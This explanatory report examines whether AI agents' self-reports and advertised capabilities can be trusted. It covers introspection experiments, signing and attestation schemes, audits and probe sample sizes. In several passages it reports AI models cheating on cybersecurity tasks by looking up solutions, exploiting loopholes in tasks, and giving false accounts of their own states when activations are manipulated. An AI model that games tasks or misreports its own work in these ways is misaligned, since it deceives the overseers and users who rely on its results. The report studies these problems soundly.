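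A correct self-report can fail this definition. Aoki and colleagues describe research by Song and others on sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. A model had seemed able to tell its own temperature after writing a sentence. But it generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Another model that read the same text estimated the temperature just as well.

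### Comparing a model with an outsider

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) devised the test that most later work builds on. They trained a model to predict features of its own answers, then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model predicts itself better on new questions, the training examples can't explain the difference, because both models had them.

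A typical question showed the model the start of a sentence and asked what the second character of its continuation would be. The models had to answer without first reasoning in writing. They trained on 30,000 examples from six sets of questions and were tested on six other sets. Binder and colleagues also swapped the roles of the two models, since one might do better simply because it was more capable.

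| Behaviour to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Features of Llama 3.1 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Features of GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |
| Whether a hint or challenge would sway Llama | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

For short answers, each model predicted itself 13 to 17 percentage points more accurately than another model did. More training examples would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000. The models needed training to predict themselves well. Before training, GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 32.6% of the time, little better than always guessing the most common answer.

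Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although none of the new training examples involved predictions.

Llama had no such advantage in predicting its own sycophancy (last row of the table). It could predict fairly well whether a question such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer, but GPT-4o could predict this about Llama at least as well. The planner faces the same question when it asks whether Harrow's agent will stand by a correct summary under pressure.

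Models also did no better than simple guessing at predicting features of long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by working out its answer internally and then reading off the feature. For example, if the next word would be "Fuji", the second character is "u". A model can do this for one word but probably not for a longer text, such as a story or a summary of a liability clause, where each word depends on the ones before it.

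### Describing tendencies learned in training

The planner wants to know about general tendencies, and models can sometimes describe those too. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing gambles over guaranteed payments, without any text that described the behaviour. The models trained to choose gambles described themselves as risk-seeking when asked about their attitude to risk.

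Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated this with smaller models and a very slight change to a single layer. All the answers from the gambling model fitted its training, as did 85% of those from a model trained to write insecure code. Adding one fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity could produce nearly the same self-descriptions. The patterns for gambling and insecure code were almost unrelated, and adding either one rarely produced the other's self-description.

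These models may not have examined themselves. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that training a model to take risks may also train it to call itself risk-seeking. The description would then be true, but the model would have no general ability to describe itself that the planner could rely on for other tendencies.

Plunkett and colleagues tried to get more detailed reports. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a flat. Each option had five attributes, and the character chose the option with the higher total

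w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅,

where x is the level of an attribute on a standard scale and w is a random weight between −100 and 100. If Macbeth gave size a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −40, and nothing else differed, a flat with levels of 0.5 and 0.9 would score 4. One with levels of 0.4 and 0.2 would score 24, so he would take the smaller flat with the lower ceiling.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini trained on 50 choices by each character but never saw the weights behind those choices. The researchers inferred the weights each model had learned from a fresh set of its choices, then asked the model to state them in separate conversations. The stated and learned weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense can't explain this correlation, because the weights were random and the models' guesses before training were almost unrelated to them.

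Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlations for new characters and new kinds of choice, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The models had no instilled preferences for these and relied on their own assumptions. Common sense could help them here, because both their choices and their reports may follow what most people want from a breakfast cereal, for example.

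This is the most encouraging result for self-reports. A planner could use even a roughly accurate statement that Harrow's agent gives brevity twice the weight of completeness. But a correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44% of the variation in the weights unexplained, and every test involved choosing between two options with listed attributes. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the reports came from introspection or from facts about themselves that the models had stored during training.

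### Placing a concept in a model's internal activity

An experimenter can test more directly whether a report depends on an internal state by changing that state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several Claude models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations for a request to talk about, for example, the word "dust", subtracted the average for other words, and used the difference as a pattern for the concept of dust. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts", added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

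A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with injections at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injections did not make it say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

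In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had influenced the model's wording even though the model denied detecting it. Even successful answers included details about how the thought felt, which Lindsey could not verify and thinks the model may have invented.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the word was intentional. The model normally called it an accident. If Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the word appeared, the model accepted it as intentional. So the model's answers seem to draw on its earlier internal states, but someone who can alter those states can also make the model give a false account of what it did.

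### Simpler explanations

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results do not show introspection. They require that a report depend on internal states in a way that the input alone cannot account for, and that it come from a representation of those states. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold could always be right without monitoring itself in this sense.

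Singh and colleagues found that some earlier experiments did not rule out the possibility that the model was relying on the input alone. Li Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations and shown the model labelled examples. The model could then label new sentences, apparently by monitoring its activations. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the encodings of the individual words, from before the model had processed them in context, and it did at least as well as the model. When they defined the groups in a way unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the larger group.

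Lindsey's experiment meets the condition about the input, since the injection leaves no trace in the text. Singh and colleagues tested what the models were detecting. They added trials with no injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had roughly reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. The models still could not tell the two kinds of trial apart when the researchers offered "manipulation through the text" as a possible answer. They may therefore detect only that something is unusual.

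However, Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models lack introspection, and they could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. In one of Lindsey's experiments, models could both name a concept injected while they read a sentence and copy the sentence correctly, so they did not simply confuse injected concepts with text. But the question specified which of the two to report, which is easier than working out where something odd came from. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text fixed and found internal components that influence both whether a model reports an intervention and which position it names. These effects are hard to explain by the input alone.

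Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, take a position in between. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 54% of usable trials at the most sensitive layer, but it named the right concept no more than 14% of the time at any layer. About three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". If the model could partly read the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept, and they were not.

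Injection also made Qwen agree with some absurd claims. At one setting, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still think it detects something real. Models may instead be reacting to how badly an injection disrupts their processing. The usual comparison is with a random injection of the same size, but *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that injections of the same size may not be equally disruptive.

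The planner does not need to settle what counts as introspection, because a crude alarm would be useful if it were accurate, but it does need to know what triggers the alarm. If Harrow's agent reports that something feels wrong with a lease, its explanation might be no better than "apple", and the cause might be an ambiguous clause or an unusual typeface.

### Repeating the comparison on harder questions

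Binder's test has given mostly negative results on questions closer to the planner's. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an edit to a prompt would change what they did. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts because two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

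Training made models much better at predicting such effects on their own behaviour. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on each other's behaviour as well as their own, each model predicted the effects on the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. On the wider set of questions, Claude Opus 4.8 discriminated about as well as the trained models just by reading the conversation.

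Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, also found that training helps models predict their own behaviour, but usually gives them no advantage over other models predicting it. Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. One pair of models showed an advantage on one kind of question. More capable models still make simple mistakes about themselves. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a misleading remark added to a sum would not change their answer, but it changed GPT-5.5's answer in 9 of 10 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10.

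Three other comparisons point the same way:

- *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested five families of models and found no consistent advantage for a model predicting whether its own answers were right.
- *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) asked models to predict which considerations their forecasts would turn on. Self-knowledge was worth about one point, while changing the model that extracted those considerations from the forecasts moved the result by 6 to 14.
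- According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models' statements about whether a sentence is grammatical matched the probabilities they assigned to sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

Small models might lack an ability that larger ones have. In Binder's experiments, GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point, and Karvonen's two models were small. But small size can't explain all the negative results, because *Generalized Correctness Models* included models with about 70 billion parameters, roughly the size of Binder's Llama.

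The best recent evidence that models have special access to facts about themselves comes from *Introspective Coupling* (2026). A model trained to explain its own behaviour did so better than an outside model trained to explain that same behaviour. The training also changed the model's behaviour, as self-prediction training did slightly in Binder's experiments, but its explanations matched the new behaviour better than the old behaviour used for the training examples. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is not universal or reliable. That seems right, and a planner questioning an unfamiliar agent seldom has those conditions.

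### Accurate reports that ignore the internal state

Training can produce accurate reports that do not depend on the state they describe. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report how active one of their own neurons was at a given word. The reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value while the model was running, the reports for many neurons, especially in later layers, did not change to match. In those cases, the model had learned to estimate the value from other signals that usually accompany it.

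Tang and colleagues largely fixed this by including replaced values in the training. The improved reports also stayed more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, but the ability did not extend to neurons or layers left out of the training.

Harrow could have the same problem if it trained its agent to say when it was guessing. Long clauses are often ambiguous, so the agent might learn to say "I am guessing" whenever a clause is long. It would then score well in Harrow's tests but give no warning about a short clause with two possible meanings.

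### From one moment to a whole job

Even if an agent had real access to its internal states, it could at best notice that it is uncertain about the clause it is reading. An entry on an agent card would have to give the rate at which the agent guesses across hundreds of clauses it has not read yet, and no single internal state contains that rate. The model also could not learn from its activations whether Harrow keeps copies of the contracts, because that depends on software outside the model.

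Momentary access would be more useful as a warning during the job. If the agent went wrong on 40 of the planner's 400 contracts and noticed this as often as Opus 4.1 noticed injected concepts, it would flag 8 of the 40 bad summaries and miss 32. No experiment has shown that the rates carry over, so these figures only indicate the scale. With no false alarms, the planner should check the flagged summaries, but an unflagged one would still have about an 8% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% before. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. At that rate the agent would also flag about 11 good summaries, so more than half of its warnings would be false.

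Training might raise these rates, but an operator has to check the result again after every update. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with fictional characters on Qwen3 32B and measured the model at different points in its training. At an early point, the model's choices had a 0.82 correlation with the characters' preferences, but its reports of those preferences had only a 0.25 correlation with its choices. After more training on choices alone, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Two smaller models learned to choose just as well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

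Atkinson and colleagues could distinguish models that reported accurately from those that didn't by examining their internals. Choosing and reporting relied on more similar parts of the network in the accurate models than in the inaccurate ones. The planner can't make this check through an A2A connection, and the researchers have tried it only on models they trained for the purpose.

If Harrow retrains its agent to flag more ambiguous clauses, the agent's behaviour may change well before its description does. Zeng and colleagues advise users to check self-reports against observed behaviour even after training, and warn that an unreliable report can be worse than none. To make that check, Harrow would have to measure how often its agent flags ambiguous clauses, and could then publish that measurement instead of the agent's own estimate.

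## Verification by third parties

If Harrow measures how often its agent is right and publishes the result, the planner still has only Harrow's claim to rely on. Outside parties can add evidence by issuing attestations or running tests. Attestations are signed statements about an agent, and a caller can check who signed them and whether they have been altered.

Suppose Harrow's card now includes the sentence "97% of our summaries are correct, including those of scanned contracts". The agent summarizes 97% of typed contracts correctly, but only 12% of scans. The planner has 400 contracts, 80 of which are scans, so about 320 of the summaries, or 80%, should be correct.

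| Kind of assurance | What a successful check proves | A lie it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the card | The holder of a certain key signed this text, and nobody has changed it since | A card that someone altered on the way |
| Registry entry tied to a domain | The operator controlled this domain and declared this version | An impostor on a different domain |
| Hardware attestation | A particular program is running | A cheaper program under the old name |
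| Credential | A named issuer vouches for the statement | An invented endorsement |
| Audit | The agent got this score on these tasks on this date | An inflated success rate |

Harrow's false sentence can pass all of these checks except the last.

### Signed cards

To sign an A2A card, the operator converts it to a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that any two programs holding the same card produce identical text. The operator then signs this text with a private key. The caller rebuilds the text and checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if a single character has changed. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the signature identifies the key and the address from which to fetch it. The caller must decide in advance which addresses it trusts, because otherwise an attacker could replace the card, sign the replacement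 and point to their own key.

Signing protects the planner from substituted cards. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, explains that anyone who can substitute a card can redirect calls to another server or remove a login requirement. But signing and checking are both optional, which is why *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls the protection a baseline.

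Harrow can put a valid signature on its card with the 97% figure included. The signature would make it hard for Harrow to deny later that it made the claim, which could help the planner in a lawsuit, but it doesn't make the summaries any better.

### A name tied to a domain

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for establishing who operates an agent. A registration authority has the operator prove that it controls its web domain. The authority then issues a certificate for a name that combines the domain with the agent's version number, and records the registration in a public log. The log's operators can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones without detection.

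Callers can choose between bronze, silver and gold checks. Bronze relies on certificates, silver adds a check through the domain name system, and gold also checks the log. A gold result would give the planner strong evidence that it had reached the registered agent on Harrow's domain. The name could be mistaken for a rating of the agent's quality, but an agent that is wrong half the time can still get gold.

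The planner also needs to know which domain is Harrow's. Someone who buys a similar-looking domain can prove control of it just as easily. Checking a legal identifier for the company would let the planner tell the two apart, but ANS makes that identifier optional. A hijacked domain is harder to deal with. When a new operator registers an agent on a domain that already has one, the authority must revoke the older registration. That rule makes sense after a sale, but after a hijacking the authority would be revoking Harrow's registration.

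ANS requires a new version number whenever the software changes, but the operator has to report the change. Courtney and colleagues describe a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model while its certificate stays valid. Their design includes a monitor that compares the live card and domain records with the logged ones. If Harrow swapped its model without changing its card, the monitor would find no difference.

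*Verifiable identity for AI agents*, the Agent Name Service project's website, offers working software but describes the specifications as drafts. It leaves applications to set what an identified agent may do.

### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key that the operator cannot extract. A caller that knows the expected program's fingerprint can check that this program is running. Allen and colleagues describe the result as assurance that an output came from running a given program on a given input. They note that organisations are sometimes suspected of running a different program from the one they claim to run.

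Attestation would help with some of Harrow's other claims. If a reviewer has found that the code keeps no copies of contracts, a caller can check that its contracts will go to that code. The caller still relies on the hardware being secure and on the reviewer having understood the code.

Attestation does not disprove the 97% claim, since the attested program is the same one that misreads scans. If Harrow's program sends each clause to another company's model over the internet, the fingerprint also fails to cover that model, which does most of the processing.

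Two proposals would extend attestation to models. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) covers the integrity of a model's parameters, the origin of its training data and the rules on which data it may access. *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025) combines a fingerprint of the model with a list of the agent's capabilities, such as planning methods and styles of reasoning. Because a machine can compute the fingerprint but somebody has to write the list, a caller that receives both in one signed token may wrongly trust the list as much as the fingerprint.

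### Credentials and profiles

A credential is a signed statement by an issuer about somebody else, and its value depends on what the issuer checked before signing. In Huang's draft, an outside body can endorse an agent's claims or just the schema, which is the format of the claims. The draft's own example endorses just the schema. A certificate of this kind could correctly state that Harrow had filled in the form properly, but it would not show that Harrow's claims were true.

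*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) proposes that every skill an agent advertises should come with a credential from the skill's distributor. A caller would check who issued the credential and whether it belongs to the agent, is still valid and fits the agent's permissions. According to the paper, an agent could then not advertise skills it does not hold, where holding a skill means having received it from a recognised distributor. An agent can hold a contract-summary skill in this sense and still summarise contracts badly, and the distributor may earn money from every agent that holds the skill. The paper reports no results from using the design.

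Some credentials let an agent choose what to reveal. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) describes a system in which a registry signs a card that shows sensitive fields only as fingerprints. The registry adds a random string to the contents of each hidden field before computing the fingerprint, so that nobody can identify the contents by guessing. The agent later shows a caller the fields it chooses to reveal, and the caller recomputes their fingerprints to confirm that they match those on the card.

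Agents can have legitimate reasons to hide fields, such as keeping internal functions from strangers. But when they do this routinely, the planner can infer much less from a missing test result.

van Bussel (2026), in *Agent Capability and Profile Model (ACPM)*, is unusually frank about what a standard format can achieve. A profile can list an agent's capabilities, prices, service levels and degree of trust, and it can mark a capability as partial or absent, which A2A cards have no field for. Verifying any of these claims is explicitly out of scope. An operator may declare the highest trust level, "enterprise", with no evidence. The next level down but one is "verified", and an operator may use it after checking its own claims. Any profile that has at least one listed capability and declares "verified" or higher meets the format's "Trusted" conformance level. Harrow could therefore meet it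 by typing a few words.

van Bussel tells callers to demand evidence from an outside party before relying on the top levels. That is sound advice, but a program that filters agents by the word "Trusted" won't follow it.

All these drafts are proposals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Posting a draft does not mean the IETF has approved it, and each draft expires after six months unless its authors renew or replace it.

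| Subject of the draft | Author | Latest revision listed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service | Courtney and colleagues | April 2026 | Individual submission; expiry date 15 October 2026 |
| Capability attestation | Huang | June 2025 | Individual submission; expired and archived in December 2025 |
| Attestation of models and data | Messous | February 2026 | Expiry date 27 August 2026 |
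| Selective disclosure | Nandakumar and Jennings | March 2026 | Expired; replaced by a draft under a new name |
| Capability profiles | van Bussel | June 2026 | Expiry date 27 December 2026 |

### Registries on a blockchain

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents on blockchains, and it has more published usage data than the IETF proposals. One of its three registries gives each agent an identity, another collects ratings from clients, and the third is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 to 13 May.

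| Blockchain | Registered agents | With a valid registration file | With a valid file and a working address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 29.3% | 3% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 83.3% | 4% |
| Base | 50,985 | 26.9% | 15% |

Of more than 173,000 registered agents, only about 12,000 (7%) had a valid file and an address that responded. Many of the others were placeholders. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created nearly half of the identities. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, which also found many registrations and little activity.

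The ratings are little help, since Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as part of coordinated groups of fake accounts. Owners can also transfer an agent's identity, so a buyer can take over a record that someone else built.

The third registry would be the most useful to the planner, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on the three live networks. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left it out because it held no meaningful data. Even a working version might not catch Harrow's claim. The methods planned for it include rerunning a program, proving mathematically that it ran correctly, and using hardware attestation. All of them can show that a summary came from the declared program, but none compares the summary with the contract.

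### Who audits agents

An auditor can give the agent both typed and scanned contracts and have a lawyer compare the summaries with the originals. On 200 contracts like the planner's, Harrow's agent would get about 160 right. It would need 194 to match its claim, so the audit would show that the claim is false.

Few agents seem to have had such an audit. The AI Agent Index lists no public information on third-party testing for 23 of its 30 agents. Existing auditors differ in what they examine and who pays them.

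Government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some of the most capable models before release. Taxpayers fund them, but they have mostly obtained early access through voluntary agreements with developers. METR, a non-profit research organisation, does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it accepts free access to models and computing credits. Both arrangements avoid the most obvious conflict of interest, which is being paid by the developer under evaluation. However, evaluators still have a reason to stay on good terms with a developer if they need its cooperation to test the next model.

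Deeper access can also come with conditions. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it access to the model's reasoning and answered questions about its training. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this in the report and wrote that none of its other published reports had needed such approval. An evaluator without that access could have published without OpenAI's approval but would have had less evidence to work from.

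Commercial auditors usually work for the company they audit. They often produce a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality. Courtney and colleagues list these reports among the evidence that an ANS registration can point to. Such a report might support Harrow's statement that it deletes contracts after 24 hours, but the accountants would not have read any summaries.

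The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers audits of agents together with insurance. An agent's insurer loses money if the audit misses an expensive fault, so it has a reason to be rigorous that a firm paid only for the audit lacks.

### Outside checks of developers' figures

When outsiders have repeated developers' measurements, the results have ranged from close agreement to large gaps.

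| What the figure describes | Developer's figure | Outside figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 26.3% | 24.8% |
| OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% |
| Workado's detector of AI-written text | 98% | 53% |
| Rank of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, where users vote on answers | 2nd | 32nd |

Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, produced both outside figures for OpenAI's models in 2025. Its GPT-5 result is consistent with OpenAI's, given Epoch's margin of error of 2.5 percentage points.

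The gap for o3 could have arisen without OpenAI inventing its number. OpenAI announced the result in December 2024, four months before releasing the model, and used a large amount of computing power to obtain it. Its chart also showed a lower score, in line with Epoch's later result. OpenAI then released a different version, tuned for everyday use, and Epoch tested it on a newer and larger set of problems. Still, someone who chose the model because of the "over 25%" claim would have been badly misled about the product on sale.

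The Meta model that came second in April 2025 was an experimental version adapted to appeal to voters. The version Meta released to the public came 32nd when LMArena tested it. In Workado's case, the gap arose because the independent test used a different kind of text, general-purpose writing. A figure can be accurate for one version or kind of input, as Harrow's 97% is for typed contracts, and wrong for the one the customer uses.

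These cases also show how the lower rungs could make an audit more useful. The auditor could record the fingerprint of the program it tested, and the planner could then use hardware attestation to confirm that the same program was about to receive its contracts. This would expose the switch that worries Courtney and colleagues. But every update would invalidate the audit, so an operator that updates its agent monthly would need a new audit each month or have to persuade callers that the change was harmless. If another company owns the model, that company would have to take part as well.

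### When the audited company chooses the auditor

A sceptic can object that an audit just replaces trust in Harrow with trust in Harrow's auditor. In *Trust Without Trusting*, Kroehl (2026) makes a version of this argument about systems that issue a certificate once certain conditions hold. Somebody has to measure whether they hold, and that party gains the power the system was supposed to remove.

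Good evidence for the objection comes from another industry. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have yearly environmental audits, and factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described a two-year experiment there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

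Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring more honest people. Factories in the new system also reduced their pollution.

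The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. But it does show that auditors measuring the same things can produce nearly worthless reports under one set of incentives and useful ones under another. The sceptic is therefore right about an auditor that Harrow picks and pays, but not about all auditors.

A registry could copy the Gujarat scheme by charging each operator a fee, assigning testers at random, paying them a fixed amount and having a second tester repeat some of the work. But in Gujarat the law required the audits, and factories could not easily move. Harrow could list its agent in another registry that does not require audits. The scheme works for agents only if enough callers refuse to use unaudited ones, or if a regulator requires audits.

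### Checking the auditor

Kroehl proposes to solve the problem of the trusted measurer by publishing data from which anyone can recalculate the result. Kroehl, who runs MolTrust, a company that sells this kind of infrastructure, applies the idea to the narrow question of whether a marketplace's owner followed its own rules for admitting members. The proposed signal appears only if five conditions hold: a waiting period has passed, enough genuine participants have joined, they belong to enough independent groups, no single participant holds too large a share, and no single group does. Each condition makes it harder to get the signal by inventing participants.

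The same principle applies to audits. An auditor could publish the 200 contracts, the agent's summaries, the lawyer's verdict on each and the rule for calculating the score. A reader who doubted the result could recalculate the score, disagree with a verdict or run the agent again. The second run would give a slightly different score, because language models do not always give the same answer, but the number of correct summaries would not rise from 160 to 194.

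Published records do not help if Harrow publishes only the audits it likes. Suppose an auditor tests 50 contracts and certifies any agent that gets at least 45 right. An agent that is right 80% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing. If Harrow hires ten honest auditors who test the agent independently, the chance that at least one certifies it is about 39%, and Harrow can publish that report and withhold the rest.

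A public log can prevent this if auditors have to register each audit before it starts. The planner would then see one pass and nine failures or missing reports. The technology already exists in the ANS log, which gives callers proof that an entry is present and that the log has only been added to, so the log's operator cannot delete an entry unnoticed. But ANS uses the log for registrations, and an agent's operator decides which audits to mention on the agent's card. Someone would also have to notice audits that were never logged.

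Neither measure corrects a biased choice of tests. If the auditor used 200 typed contracts, Harrow's agent would get about 194 right. Every record would be genuine, every recalculation would give 97%, and the planner would still receive a wrong summary for one contract in five. The bias could be accidental, since typed contracts are easier to collect. Publication helps only readers who think to check whether the sample includes scans, and a planner comparing 20 agents by their scores probably won't check.

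Published tests can also end up in models' training data. Auditors therefore keep many tests private, which prevents outsiders from recalculating the results. Tests that use real supplier contracts may have to stay private anyway, for confidentiality reasons.

FrontierMath shows how awkward the compromise can be. Epoch kept most of the problems from the public, but OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch withheld a smaller set from OpenAI. Outsiders had to trust Epoch's account of these arrangements, which it published only after the work was under way.

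Auditors can reduce the problem but not remove it. Before testing, an auditor can publish a fingerprint of the private test set, as Nandakumar and Jennings do for hidden fields on a card. When the auditor retires the test, it publishes the questions, and anyone can confirm that they weren't changed after the results came in. Until then, it can let a second auditor inspect them. However, the planner has to choose an agent before the questions become public, and it can't tell from the fingerprint whether any of the contracts in the test set were scans.

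## Testing an agent's behaviour instead of asking

A planner that can't tell whether an auditor's test set included scanned contracts can run its own test on contracts it chooses. It sends Harrow's agent a few contracts for which it already has correct summaries and compares the agent's summaries with those. A task that a caller sets to observe an agent's behaviour is called a probe.

### What a few probes can show

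In Mittal's market, a strong agent is right 92% of the time and a weak one 55%, and both types of operator write "expert" on their cards. Suppose the planner starts out thinking that Harrow's agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. After k correct answers in a row, the probability that the agent is strong is

0.92ᵏ / (0.92ᵏ + 0.55ᵏ).

| Evidence | Probability that the agent is strong |
|---|---|
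| The card reads "expert" | 50% |
| One probe, answered correctly | 63% |
| Five probes, all answered correctly | 93% |
| One probe, answered wrongly | 15% |

If a lawyer charges £20 to write each reference summary, five probes cost £100. That is cheap for a job with 400 contracts.

The result depends on which contracts the planner picks. In the last section's example, Harrow's agent got 97% of typed contracts right but 12% of scans, and a fifth of the planner's contracts were scans. Five contracts drawn at random would include no scans about a third of the time, in which case the agent would probably look excellent. If the planner picked five scans on purpose, the agent would have a 1.4% chance of getting three or more right. The planner would therefore do better to sort the contracts by kind, probe each kind separately and weight the results by how common each kind is.

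The wording of a probe also affects the result. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. All 1,518 runs were audited for cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. These cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but four models cheated more. A planner should probe an agent with the instructions planned for the real job, and try a few variations to see whether the result holds.

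It also has to read some of the work, because an automatic check can count cheating as success. With the ordinary instructions, Kouremetis's models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Developers' published scores can have the same flaw. Kouremetis notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported pass rates near 100% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, without an audit for cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, says that AI systems find and exploit loopholes in the tasks people set them. If the planner's test contracts and their summaries are on the web, an agent with internet access might find the answers there.

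### Sample sizes for rare failures

Five probes are enough to expose an agent that is wrong half the time. Rare failures need far more. If an agent fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 trials and no failures, the planner can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, so clean a result would occur less than 5% of the time. One failure in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

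The planner gains £20 from a good summary, so the failure rate it can accept depends on what a bad one costs.

| Loss from a bad summary | Highest acceptable failure rate | Probes needed, with no failures | Cost at £20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| £180 | 10% | 29 | £580 |
| £1,980 | 1% | 299 | £5,980 |
| £20,000 | 0.1% | About 3,000 | About £60,000 |

The 400 summaries can save the planner at most £8,000, so the test in the last row costs more than seven times what the job is worth. Stopping at 300 clean probes wouldn't be enough, because the failure rate could still be 1%, which would mean an average loss of £200 per summary against a gain of £20. It would be cheaper to limit the damage by having every summary checked. If the check costs £5 per summary and catches nine errors in ten, the planner needs only about 400 clean probes.

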